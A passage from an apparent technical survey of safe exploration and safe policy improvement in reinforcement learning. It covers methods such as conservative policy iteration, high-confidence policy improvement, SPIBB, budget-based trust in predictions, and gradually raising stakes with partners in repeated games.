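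Suppose the limit on total cost is $d=10$ and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. If taking the action and then returning to the default could add 3, the agent can proceed. If it could add 5, the agent must switch to the default now. Because it made the same check before the previous step, it should still have enough of the limit left to finish safely.

The agent trains its exploratory policy in a learned simulation that stops whenever the default would have to take over. The policy then receives, as reward, a cautious estimate of what the default would earn from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations that would trigger the default, unless falling back is the best option.

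SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on five simulated control tasks. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tires. Over five runs, its reward rose to about twice the default's, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise limits expected cost in every episode, and its algorithm stops exploring after a finite number of episodes, by which point it has found a nearly optimal policy.

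These guarantees depend on a default that can handle any state exploration reaches. Wendl and colleagues assume that from every state, their default incurs no more cost than the best policy would. They also need resets and describe learning without them as a crucial open problem.

### Harm that later reward can't repay

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They show that no algorithm can guarantee a good result in the face of such risks without further assumptions. Suppose one of two unfamiliar actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart without trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

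Budget-based methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that a mistake can do only limited harm. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, identify two assumptions that methods with a safe fallback generally share: a single step can exceed the limit by only a bounded amount, and the fallback stays within the limit by a known margin. If losses can be arbitrarily large, even one careless trial can have an infinite expected loss.

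Small risks also add up when the agent cannot escape a trap. At a 0.1% risk per step, an agent has a 37% chance of avoiding traps for 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of avoiding them for 10,000. To have any chance of avoiding them forever, it must reduce the risk quickly enough that the sum of the risks over all future steps is finite.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how often this happens in simulated robotics. In one task, a robot arm moved objects on a table, and anything that fell off was out of reach for good. As the target positions moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets. No runs ended this way for agents with resets, or when a shelf caught the falling objects within the arm's reach, although they fell just as often. In a navigation task, agents using methods designed to limit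 risk also got trapped.

### Known safe actions, a way home or help

One alternative is to limit the risk that the agent can't get back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as safe at a given level if an agent recalled partway through could return home with at least that probability. With a level of 99% and a recall at the end of the day, the robot couldn't take a shortcut with a 5% risk of the Ditch, however much reward it had saved.

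The agent must also be able to follow the return policy using only what it knows. Suppose one fork in the road leads home and the other is a dead end. An agent that can't tell which is which has no safe way back. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem. Their algorithm uses a test that is quick to compute but stricter, so it may reject some safe policies. It explored simulated Martian terrain more effectively than standard methods, which tended to get stuck.

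Other methods begin with actions known to be safe and work outwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes that nearby states carry similar risks, so measurements in safe states help the agent judge nearby ones. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues extended safe exploration to agents that never reset and don't know exactly how their actions will move them, in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025). Their agent follows a plan only if it leads back to a known safe region under every model consistent with the data. It can keep replanning, so it may never need to return. They tested it on car racing and drone navigation. The agent can't discover a safe way of acting that it can reach only through unsafe ones.

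When an agent can safely do nothing, it can choose to act only in familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial in one known situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation. If $L=2$, acting at a distance of 3 can't lose more than 6 units. Their agent learns only within a trusted region where the possible loss is tolerable. But if every situation it meets is far from the familiar one, it can't learn safely, and the best it can do is never act.

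The remaining option is to rely on a mentor to reduce the risk of exploring. The agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) leaves exploration to a mentor. Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. They proved that both the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. But progress can be slow. If three numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret grows like $T^{7/8}$, so the average shortfall could still be about 18% of its initial scale after a million steps.

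## Policy improvement that pays for change with evidence

An exploring agent can learn about an action only by taking it, which is how the delivery robot could end up in the Ditch. But a hospital or a company often has years of records from the policy it already uses, and can use them to judge a change before making it. Several methods start from the existing policy and allow only as much change as the evidence supports. The existing policy is again the safe default, but instead of reward, the agent now accumulates knowledge about the alternatives.

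### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Reinforcement learning programs often improve a policy by estimating the value of each action and switching to whichever looks best in every state. If the estimates are poor, a complete switch can make the policy much worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of the new policy $\pi'$ into the current policy $\pi$:

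$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

At each step, the agent follows the new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise.

An action's advantage is how much more the agent would earn by taking it once and then returning to the current policy than by following the current policy throughout. The advantage includes lasting effects, so driving into the Ditch has a large negative advantage. Let $A$ be the average advantage of the new policy's choices in the states the current policy visits. Even if $A$ is positive, the new policy may choose badly in states the current policy rarely reaches.

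At each step, the agent takes the new policy's choice with probability $\alpha$. If it has followed the old policy until then, it is in a state the old policy tends to reach, and the new choice gains $A$ on average. If it has already departed at least once, it may be in a state where the new policy does badly. After $t$ steps, the chance of an earlier departure is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, or about $\alpha t$ when $\alpha$ is small. This harm requires two departures, one to reach the bad state and another to act badly there, so it grows with $\alpha^2$.

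Let $R$ be the largest reward per step, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Kakade and Langford multiply discounted totals by $1-\gamma$, which puts performance on a scale from 0 to $R$. Adding up all the steps, and simplifying slightly, gives

$$\text{improvement}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\alpha^2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

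The right-hand side is largest at $\alpha=(1-\gamma)A/(4R)$, where the guaranteed improvement is $A^2/(8R)$. The table shows the result for $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $A=0.1$.

| Weight on the new policy | Expected gain | Possible harm | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

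The best weight is only 0.25%, and an agent would need 800 updates of this size to move from 0 to 1 on the scale. The guarantee disappears at twice the best weight.

The agent also has to estimate $A$. If its estimate of 0.1 could be off by 0.02, the algorithm uses 0.08, which lowers the weight to 0.002 and the guaranteed gain to 0.0008. The algorithm stops when the estimated advantage is too small to guarantee an improvement. With four actions and a 5% chance of any error over the whole process, estimates this precise require about four million simulated runs before each update under the standard statistical inequality that Kakade and Langford use.

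Those runs begin from states the designer chooses, so that the agent also learns about states the current policy rarely visits. The guarantee covers average performance from the chosen states, so performance from the real starting state can still fall.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tried Kakade and Langford's method on a small grid of 16 squares. The roughly 1,400 runs in their experiment were too few for the method to make a single change. They note that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to show how the method scales to larger problems, not as a practical safety guarantee.

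Modern systems estimate advantages with neural networks, which makes the errors harder to bound. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration had kept its guarantee for every update with such approximations. Later that year, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke proved in *Deep SPI* that an agent improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy, and linked the guarantee to how well the agent's learned model predicts transitions and rewards. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat PPO, a widely used method that also limits the size of updates.

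### Deploying only what passes a test

Thomas and colleagues allow large changes, but only after a statistical test. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement, uses recorded runs of the current policy.

1. Put a fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance, with 95% confidence for example.
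4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least the default's performance. Otherwise keep the default.

The test set has to stay separate because a search through many policies will turn up some that look good by luck. Testing even two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one.

The method estimates how well a candidate policy would perform by reweighting runs of the old policy, which is called importance sampling. If the old policy chose an action 30% of the time and the candidate would choose it 60% of the time, that step counts double. The weights multiply along a run, so ten such steps give a weight of 1,024. A few unusual runs can then dominate the estimate, which makes the lower bound very conservative.

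Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With their strictest lower bound, the method found a safe improvement from 900 recorded runs, or from 400 when it also limited how far the candidate could move from the default. With 5,000 runs, it moved directly to an optimal policy. They also tested a repeated version, which collects new data with each improved policy. It approved a policy worse than the default in fewer than 0.6% of cases, when they allowed 5%. It made no such errors on the grid or in an advertising problem built from a large company's data.

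The repeated version has a weaker guarantee than the paper first stated. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the upper bound on the chance of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate of one test. At 5% per test, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total risk to 5% over 20 rounds, an agent could allow 0.25% per test, but would then need more data to pass each one. The total allowed risk therefore works like a budget that every test draws on, even if the candidate fails. The experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, which the proof does not cover after the first change of policy.

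A candidate that fails the test loses all its changes, including the good ones. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that first assigns cases to the default when the better action is unclear, then tests the combined policy. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the default at most 5% of the time.

### Copying the default where data are scarce

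SPIBB, the method introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy keeps the default's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

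Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients in the same condition. Doctors gave treatment A to 60 of them, B to 36 and C to four. C has the best results, followed by B. If SPIBB requires at least ten patients before it changes how often a treatment is used, it keeps C at 4% and gives B to the other 96%. A looser variant can reduce the use of treatments with too few patients, but can't increase it. If C had the worst results, this variant would stop using it.

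SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected total is at most $\zeta$ below the default's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA_n2^{S}}{\delta}}-G.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A_n$ the number of actions, $V$ the largest possible total reward and $G$ the gain predicted from the data. More data reduce the first term, and a larger predicted gain offsets some of the remaining uncertainty.

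The main experiment used a grid of 25 squares on which the agent moved in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The default scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and compared the average results and the worst 1%. Ordinary learning improved on the default on average but often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large dataset. The default took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and ordinary learning overestimated their value when those few results were lucky. The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the default even in the worst 1% of results. The strict version did slightly less well and fell below the default in a few settings with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs.

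The experiment supports the method much better than the formula does. For this grid, with 95% confidence and a threshold of 20, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 128, although no policy can score more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action in every square. In practice, researchers choose a threshold that works well and accept a guarantee that is too loose to be useful.

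Caution can also hurt performance when the default is poor. On randomly generated problems with a bad default, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small datasets and was also safe. With a very good default, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

A fixed threshold treats nine observations very differently from ten. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with an error budget for each state:

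$$\sum_a e(a)\,\bigl|\pi(a)-\pi_b(a)\bigr|\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the default and $e(a)$ is the uncertainty about action $a$, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the budget is 0.06, and actions A and B each have an uncertainty of 0.1. Moving probability $p$ from A to B uses $0.2p$ of the budget, so the agent can move at most 0.3. If action C has an uncertainty of 0.5 because it has only 1/25 as much data, moving $p$ from A to C uses $0.6p$, so the agent can move at most 0.1. In experiments on a grid and a navigation task, this version outperformed the original.

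Nadjahi and colleagues also explain why small steps alone don't make learning from a fixed dataset safe. If each update only has to stay close to the previous policy, a long series of updates ends up at the same policy as ordinary learning, with the same mistakes. Their budget instead limits how far each new policy can be from the original default.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the data needed by pooling observations from situations that share the same probabilities. If a floor is equally slippery in 50 places, ten observations in each place give 500 that apply to all of them. They also remove actions that can't be part of the best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. Together, these techniques reduced the data requirement by several orders of magnitude in their experiments. The designer has to know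 which probabilities are the same, and the guarantee fails if the designer is wrong about this. Without shared probabilities, even the tightest bound they quote would require about 13 million observations of every action in every square of the grid example, compared with 33 million under the original formula.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies the count rule to children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The new policy can shift probability only between treatments with enough recorded cases. If no treatment has enough cases in a given condition, the policy does what the clinicians did.

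Copying the default is safe only if the default itself is safe. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB assumes it is. They add a "shield" that uses the data to calculate each action's lowest plausible chance of reaching a goal without first entering a dangerous state, and blocks actions whose chance is too low. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case results, especially with little data. The designer has to specify which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so small permitted risks can add up.

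### How this differs from saving up reward

None of these methods depends on how much the agent has earned. Zonlex, the fictional website company, might have made a fortune from its usual landing page, but if it has never shown another page, it has no data about the alternatives. SPIBB would then keep the usual page forever, while Conservative UCB, the bandit algorithm that saves up allowances, could try a new page in the tenth round. To learn from its records, Zonlex needs a default that already varies the page a little, as Müller and colleagues needed one that plays every move some of the time.

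A failed trial reduces a reward budget, so the agent can run fewer trials afterwards, but it adds to the evidence. An agent with no surplus can change its policy completely if the data are good enough. Acting on the data doesn't use them up, so a justified change can stay in place indefinitely, whereas a departure that earns less than the default reduces a reward budget every round.

Evidence can go out of date, however. Thomas and colleagues assume that the future will resemble the past, and warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't. In a game, an opponent may change strategy because the agent has changed its own. Keeping an account of expected surplus still protects the agent in that case, because the surplus is calculated against the worst reply in every round. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses the SPIBB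 rule in games, where each player departs from its current mix of strategies only in well-documented situations. But the guarantee that a new strategy is no worse, apart from estimation error, applies against the opponents' current mix, which changes as they learn.

### Using evidence in a running account

An agent can also combine the two approaches, using evidence to estimate how much a departure might lose and a running account of surplus to cover the loss. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) gave an early version, and *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) developed it further. "Off-policy evaluation" means judging one policy from data that other policies produced, as Thomas and colleagues do with importance sampling.

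The limit is the same as in conservative bandits, but it applies to whole policies instead of arms. After every episode, the total expected reward of the policies used so far must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the default's expected total over the same episodes. Before each episode, the COPTIMIST algorithm picks the policy with the highest plausible reward. It then uses all its past runs to calculate a lower bound on the reward of that policy and of every policy it has already used. If the sum of these bounds is high enough to meet the limit, it runs the chosen policy. Otherwise it runs the default.

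Suppose the default earns 10 units per episode and $\alpha=0.1$, so the agent must average at least 9. Each default episode adds an allowance of 1 to the agent's budget, which reaches 20 after 20 episodes. If the data give no information about a new policy, the agent must assume it will earn nothing, so each trial uses 9 units and the budget covers two. If the new policy is similar enough to earlier ones to have a lower bound of 7, a trial uses only 2 units and the budget covers ten. With a lower bound of 9.5, a trial adds 0.5 to the budget. High-confidence policy improvement would reject the new policy in all three cases if it required a lower bound of 10.

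As in Conservative UCB, new data can also raise the value the agent assigns to its earlier trials. Here, running one policy can raise the value assigned to earlier trials of similar policies too.

Daoudi and colleagues proved that COPTIMIST meets the limit with high probability in every episode, and that the extra regret from caution grows only logarithmically. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough that runs of one give information about another. It covers problems with continuous states and actions, which the earlier method by Garcelon and colleagues can't handle.

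In a small grid world with a trap, both methods stayed within the limit, and the earlier one learned faster. In a continuous version of Mountain Car, COPTIMIST did almost as well as an unprotected learner and never broke the limit, while the unprotected learner broke it for some time. But the limit was loose, allowing the agent to lose half the default's reward. Daoudi and colleagues also had to cap the uncertainty margins, because larger margins made the agent so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 iterations to learn. The formal guarantee no longer applies with the cap.

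Azize and Gaizi show learning failing in the inventory problem described earlier, where the best policy restocks only when supplies fall below a certain level. Their learner could represent only linear policies, which can't express this rule, and it did worse than the default throughout, but it stayed close to the default when the account was added.

For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues replaced importance sampling with neural networks that estimate each policy's value, and measured uncertainty by how much several estimates disagreed. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ordinary agent broke the limit badly at the start, while the protected agent stayed close to the default and still reached the maximum reward. In two simulated robot tasks, the protected agent met the limit most of the time. Because the networks tended to overestimate rewards, the agent had to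 be given a stricter limit to stay within the real one throughout.

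## Trusting predictions and partners step by step

With the methods in the last section, an agent judges a change using data it already has. An agent can also depart from its default by relying on something it can't check beforehand, such as an outside program's forecast or a partner's good faith. It then has to decide how much to stake on a source with no track record.

### What a wrong prediction can cost

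In matching pennies, two players each show Heads or Tails. One player, the agent, wins one unit if the coins match and loses one if they don't. The safe default is to show each side half the time, which earns zero on average. An agent that fully trusts a forecast of the opponent's move wins one unit if the forecast is right and loses one if it is wrong.

Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, compare the agent's payoff with that of the best reply to the opponent's actual play. They define missed opportunity as the largest shortfall when the agent's forecast is right, and risk as the largest shortfall when it may be wrong. They prove that in matching pennies, any strategy with a missed opportunity of at most $1-\lambda$ has a risk of at least $1+\lambda$.

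To see why, suppose the forecast is Tails and the agent nevertheless shows Heads with probability $q$. If the opponent does show Tails, the best reply earns 1 and the agent earns $1-2q$, so it misses $2q$. Keeping this to $1-\lambda$ means that $q$ can be at most $(1-\lambda)/2$. If the opponent shows Heads instead, the best reply again earns 1 but the agent earns only $2q-1$. The shortfall is then

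$$1-(2q-1)=2-2q\ \ge\ 1+\lambda.$$

An agent can reach this limit exactly by following the forecast with probability $\lambda$ and the default otherwise. It gains $\lambda$ if the forecast is right and loses $\lambda$, its worst case, if the forecast is wrong. The remaining 1 in the risk is what the default itself would fail to gain against a predictable opponent.

In matching pennies, then, the agent must risk one unit for each unit it hopes to gain. Other games offer better terms. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a budget of 0.1 could gain 0.2. The general impossibility theorem by Li and colleagues shows only that some games have terms as bad as those of matching pennies.

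The harm from a wrong forecast also depends on which opponents the forecaster could confuse. Suppose the best reply earns between 0 and 1 against every candidate opponent, and let $\eta$ measure how different two candidates can be, from 0 for identical to 2 for completely different. Risk is then at most $(1-\lambda)+\lambda\eta$. If $\eta$ is below 1, trusting the forecast fully ($\lambda=1$) lowers both the missed opportunity and this bound on risk, as long as the real opponent is one of the candidates.

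For games with changing states, Li and colleagues say their upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors, but these factors can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a game worth zero, the upper bound on missed opportunity exceeds the largest possible shortfall unless $\lambda$ is above 0.99.

Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* that an agent in a repeated game against a learning opponent generally can't escape the trade-off by trusting a forecast at first and dropping it if it fails. An agent that knows the learner's payoffs can commit to a strategy, expecting the learner to adapt to it. But no agent can in general come close to the best result of such a commitment when its advice about those payoffs is accurate and also keep its regret low when the advice is wrong. This theorem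 doesn't rule out the account, which protects only the guaranteed value.

### Following advice within a cost limit

Researchers who design algorithms around untrusted predictions use two measures, defined in the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026). Consistency compares the algorithm's cost with the lowest possible cost when the prediction is perfect, and robustness makes the same comparison for any prediction. An algorithm might cost at most 10% more than the minimum with perfect predictions and at most three times the minimum with bad ones. The survey warns that good figures on both measures don't ensure good results when the prediction is slightly wrong.

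The trade-off can be much steeper than in matching pennies. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (2022) studies decisions where changing position itself has a cost. If an algorithm must come within a fraction $\delta$ of the minimum cost when predictions are perfect, its worst-case cost with bad predictions grows exponentially in $1/\delta$. The paper also proves that an algorithm can't benefit from predictions in this problem unless it has some form of memory, such as a running account.

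Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, give such an account to a learning agent. One of their examples is a data center that delays flexible computing jobs until cleaner electricity is available. The safe default finishes jobs promptly, and the learned policy tries to reduce emissions. Delay counts as a cost, and after every round $h$ the agent's total cost $J_h$ must satisfy

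$$J_h\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\,J_h^{\text{default}}+hb.$$

Each round therefore brings an allowance of $\alpha$ times the default's cost in that round, plus a fixed amount $b$. The agent starts with only the first round's allowance. Lower emissions don't add to the budget, because the limit applies only to delay.

An agent has a true surplus when it causes less delay than the default would have, but the algorithm never credits that surplus. Once the agent departs from the default, the algorithm can't observe how much delay the default would have caused, so it uses a cautious estimate that is never higher than the agent's own delay. The whole budget therefore comes from allowances, although observing actual delays can still make it larger.

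Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $b=0$ and the default costs at least 1 unit per round. Before the first round, the agent has a guaranteed budget of only 0.1. If each unit of departure could add 2 units of cost over the rest of the episode, the agent can depart by 0.05. Now suppose it follows the default for four rounds, each costing 4. Each round adds 0.4 to the budget. With the 0.1 guaranteed for the next round, the budget is 1.7, so the agent can depart by 0.85.

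The agent must count a departure's later effects against its surplus, because a job delayed now may hold up others. The method requires a known bound on how sharply costs can respond to the agent's actions, and a default that keeps disturbances from growing indefinitely. Under these conditions, the agent stays within the limit in every round of every episode. In an experiment on carbon-aware computing, it never broke the limit, while ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

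If the best policy is further from the default than the budget allows, the protection can make the agent perform worse than that policy in every episode, however much it learns. Yang and colleagues' regret bound therefore includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

A designer can also use the advice as the reference point. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that simulates both a cautious policy and an advised one. The algorithm then takes the most cautious action that keeps its result within a set factor of the advised policy's. This limits how much caution can worsen the result when the advice is good.

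Partial trust isn't always worthwhile. *Timely Information Updating for Mobile Devices Without and With ML Advice* (2025) analyzes a limiting case in which it brings almost no benefit and weakens the worst-case protection. In that case, the device should follow the advice completely if the advice has a good enough reliability guarantee, and otherwise ignore it.

### Partners with interests of their own

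In games that aren't zero-sum, both players can gain, and a partner pursuing its own interests may have no reason to push the agent down to its guaranteed value.

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, designed Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS) for such games. The agent has a prediction $p$ of the other player's strategy. It assumes that the other player will follow $p$ with probability $w$ and will otherwise make the reply that is best for itself, written $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$. RSRS picks the strategy $\sigma$ that maximizes

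$$w\,u(\sigma,p)+(1-w)\,u(\sigma,\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)),$$

subject to a safety margin $r$: no move by the other player may bring the agent's average payoff more than $r$ below the guaranteed value.

Damer and Gini illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and Lizard. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Some pairs of moves also add 0.5 to both players' payoffs, and others subtract 0.5 from both. Choosing among the five moves with equal probability guarantees an average payoff of zero. The table shows the agent's average payoff for three strategies when the prediction is Rock.

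| Agent's strategy | Prediction is right | Other player makes its own best reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, Scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With a margin of 1.5, RSRS picks the middle strategy when $w$ is below 0.6 and Spock when it is above. The middle strategy does well against a self-interested player because Rock is a best reply to it. But Paper is an equally good reply and would leave the agent with −0.1, so in practice the agent might shift its mix slightly to make Rock strictly better. The worst case occurs only if the other player accepts a lower payoff to hurt the agent.

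Damer and Gini set $r$ with the account from Safe Policy Selection, including its shrinking allowances. They estimate $w$ by comparing how well the prediction and self-interest each explain the other player's past moves.

The tests of RSRS ran for 100 rounds, averaged over 100 repetitions, and deliberately used a poor predictor that only counts past moves. Against an opponent that knew the agent's strategy and made its own best reply, RSRS needed 10 to 20 observations to recognize this behavior and then profited from it, while Safe Policy Selection alone earned only the guaranteed value. Against an opponent trying to hurt the agent, both methods soon returned to the default, but RSRS without the margin did not.

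The results were similar in Traveller's Dilemma, where each player names an amount from 1 to 10, both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it takes one extra unit from the other. Against a self-interested opponent, RSRS did well while Safe Policy Selection drifted towards the equilibrium, in which both players name 1.

A safety margin is also meaningless if the other player has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so all of them fall within the margin. Damer and Gini don't use Safe Policy Selection in such games.

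RSRS also can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players would gain from mutual cooperation, but in a single round each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Damer points out in *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games* that RSRS never picks a move that another move always beats. A large budget would let the agent risk cooperating, but RSRS looks only one round ahead, so it still defects.

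*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) presents M-Qubed, an agent that considers how its moves affect later rounds. It has a seed, called its risk tolerance, and becomes more cautious as its accumulated loss approaches that amount. At half the tolerance it uses its cautious rule about 0.1% of the time, and at 90% about 35% of the time. If its loss reaches the tolerance, it plays the default forever, so its long-run average can't fall below the guaranteed value. But if a partner is slow to learn to cooperate, M-Qubed may use up the seed first and never find out that the partner has improved.

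### Starting small

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who choose together how the stakes will change over time. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small, and untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves. Trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. A research grant summary on Grantome gives the example of arms reduction, which countries usually agree on in phases. A single huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept its word while the other cheated.

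The speed of the increase matters too. *One Step at a Time* (2020) proves, in a model of group coordination, that raising the stakes gradually works at least as well as starting low and then jumping to high stakes, which works at least as well as starting high.

Biologists have proposed a similar strategy, raise-the-stakes, to explain cooperation between unrelated animals. An animal invests a little at first and invests more if its partner matches it. *The development of cooperative relationships* describes an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Participants gave more over successive rounds and tended to match changes in what their partners gave.

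None of these strategies needs an explicit account, but one is easy to add. Suppose an agent entrusts money to a partner each round. A cooperative partner returns it with a 50% gain, and a cheat keeps it. The safe default is not to trade, which earns zero. The agent starts with a seed budget of 1 unit and always stakes its whole budget.

| Round | Stake | Agent's total if the partner cooperates | Agent's total if the partner cheats |
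|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.38 | −1 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 4.06 | −1 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 6.59 | −1 |

The agent uses the gains from each cooperative round to increase its stake in the next. By round 5, the stake consists of the 1-unit seed and 4.06 units of gains from earlier rounds. No matter when the partner cheats, the agent can never end more than 1 unit behind.

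### The patient exploiter

The main objection is that a partner who plans to cheat can behave well until the stake is large. In the example, cheating gains the partner 1 unit in the first round and about 38 in the tenth.

Starting small exposes a cheat early only if the cheat gains nothing by waiting for higher stakes. Suppose an exploiter gains nothing from honest rounds and values a unit received one round later at 0.9 units now. If stakes rise by 50% a round, waiting one round makes the theft worth $0.9\times1.5=1.35$ times as much, so the exploiter waits. If stakes rise by less than about 11% a round, the exploiter does better by cheating at once. The account would allow the faster growth, because it requires only that the agent can cover the loss. If the exploiter doesn't mind waiting at all, even slow growth makes waiting worthwhile.

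A deceiver also gives up less in trade than in poker, where an opponent loses at least as much on bait as it can later win back. In trade, an exploiter may profit from the honest rounds as well.

In Damer and Gini's experiment, one opponent switched strategy, though not as a planned deception. It watched the agent for 50 rounds and then played the best reply to what it had seen. By then the agent had built up a very large safety margin and was confident that the opponent wasn't making best replies. Neither safeguard reacted to the switch, and the agent adapted only after its predictor had adjusted to the opponent's new strategy.

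Good behavior during a trial period may also be weak evidence of how a partner will behave later. In *The Trust-Building Game* (2025), a player makes sacrifices to signal trustworthiness only until the other player's trust passes a threshold. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, warns that an opponent can use moves that look generous but require no sacrifice to deceive an agent that returns favors.

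The cap on the agent's total loss holds however long the exploiter waits, but it doesn't protect the gains from the honest rounds or limit what the exploiter takes. The cap also depends on knowing the most a partner could take. If the agent entrusts a partner with 5 units but the partner can reach 20, one betrayal can push the agent's loss past the cap. If the agent keeps a single budget for ten partners, it can lose the gains from nine honest ones to the tenth. A separate budget for each partner would prevent that.

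An agent can keep more of its gains by staking less than the account allows. The next table compares three rules, each with a seed of 1, for an agent that stops trading once a partner cheats.

| Stake each round | Partner cheats in round 1 | Partner cheats in round 10 | Partner cooperates for 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | −1 | −1 | 56.67 |
| Half the budget | −0.50 | 2.73 | 8.31 |
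| Whole budget, up to 2 units | −1 | 6.25 | 9.25 |

A ceiling of 2 units also removes most of the reason to wait, because the stake stops growing in the third round. But with an honest partner, the agent earns less than a fifth of what it could have earned by staking everything.

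## Should past gains license present risks?

In the trust example above, the agent staked 1 unit on its partner in round 1 and 5.06 units in round 5. After four honest rounds, it had some evidence about the partner and more money to risk. Evidence can change which option is best, but it is less obvious why the agent's winnings should change it.

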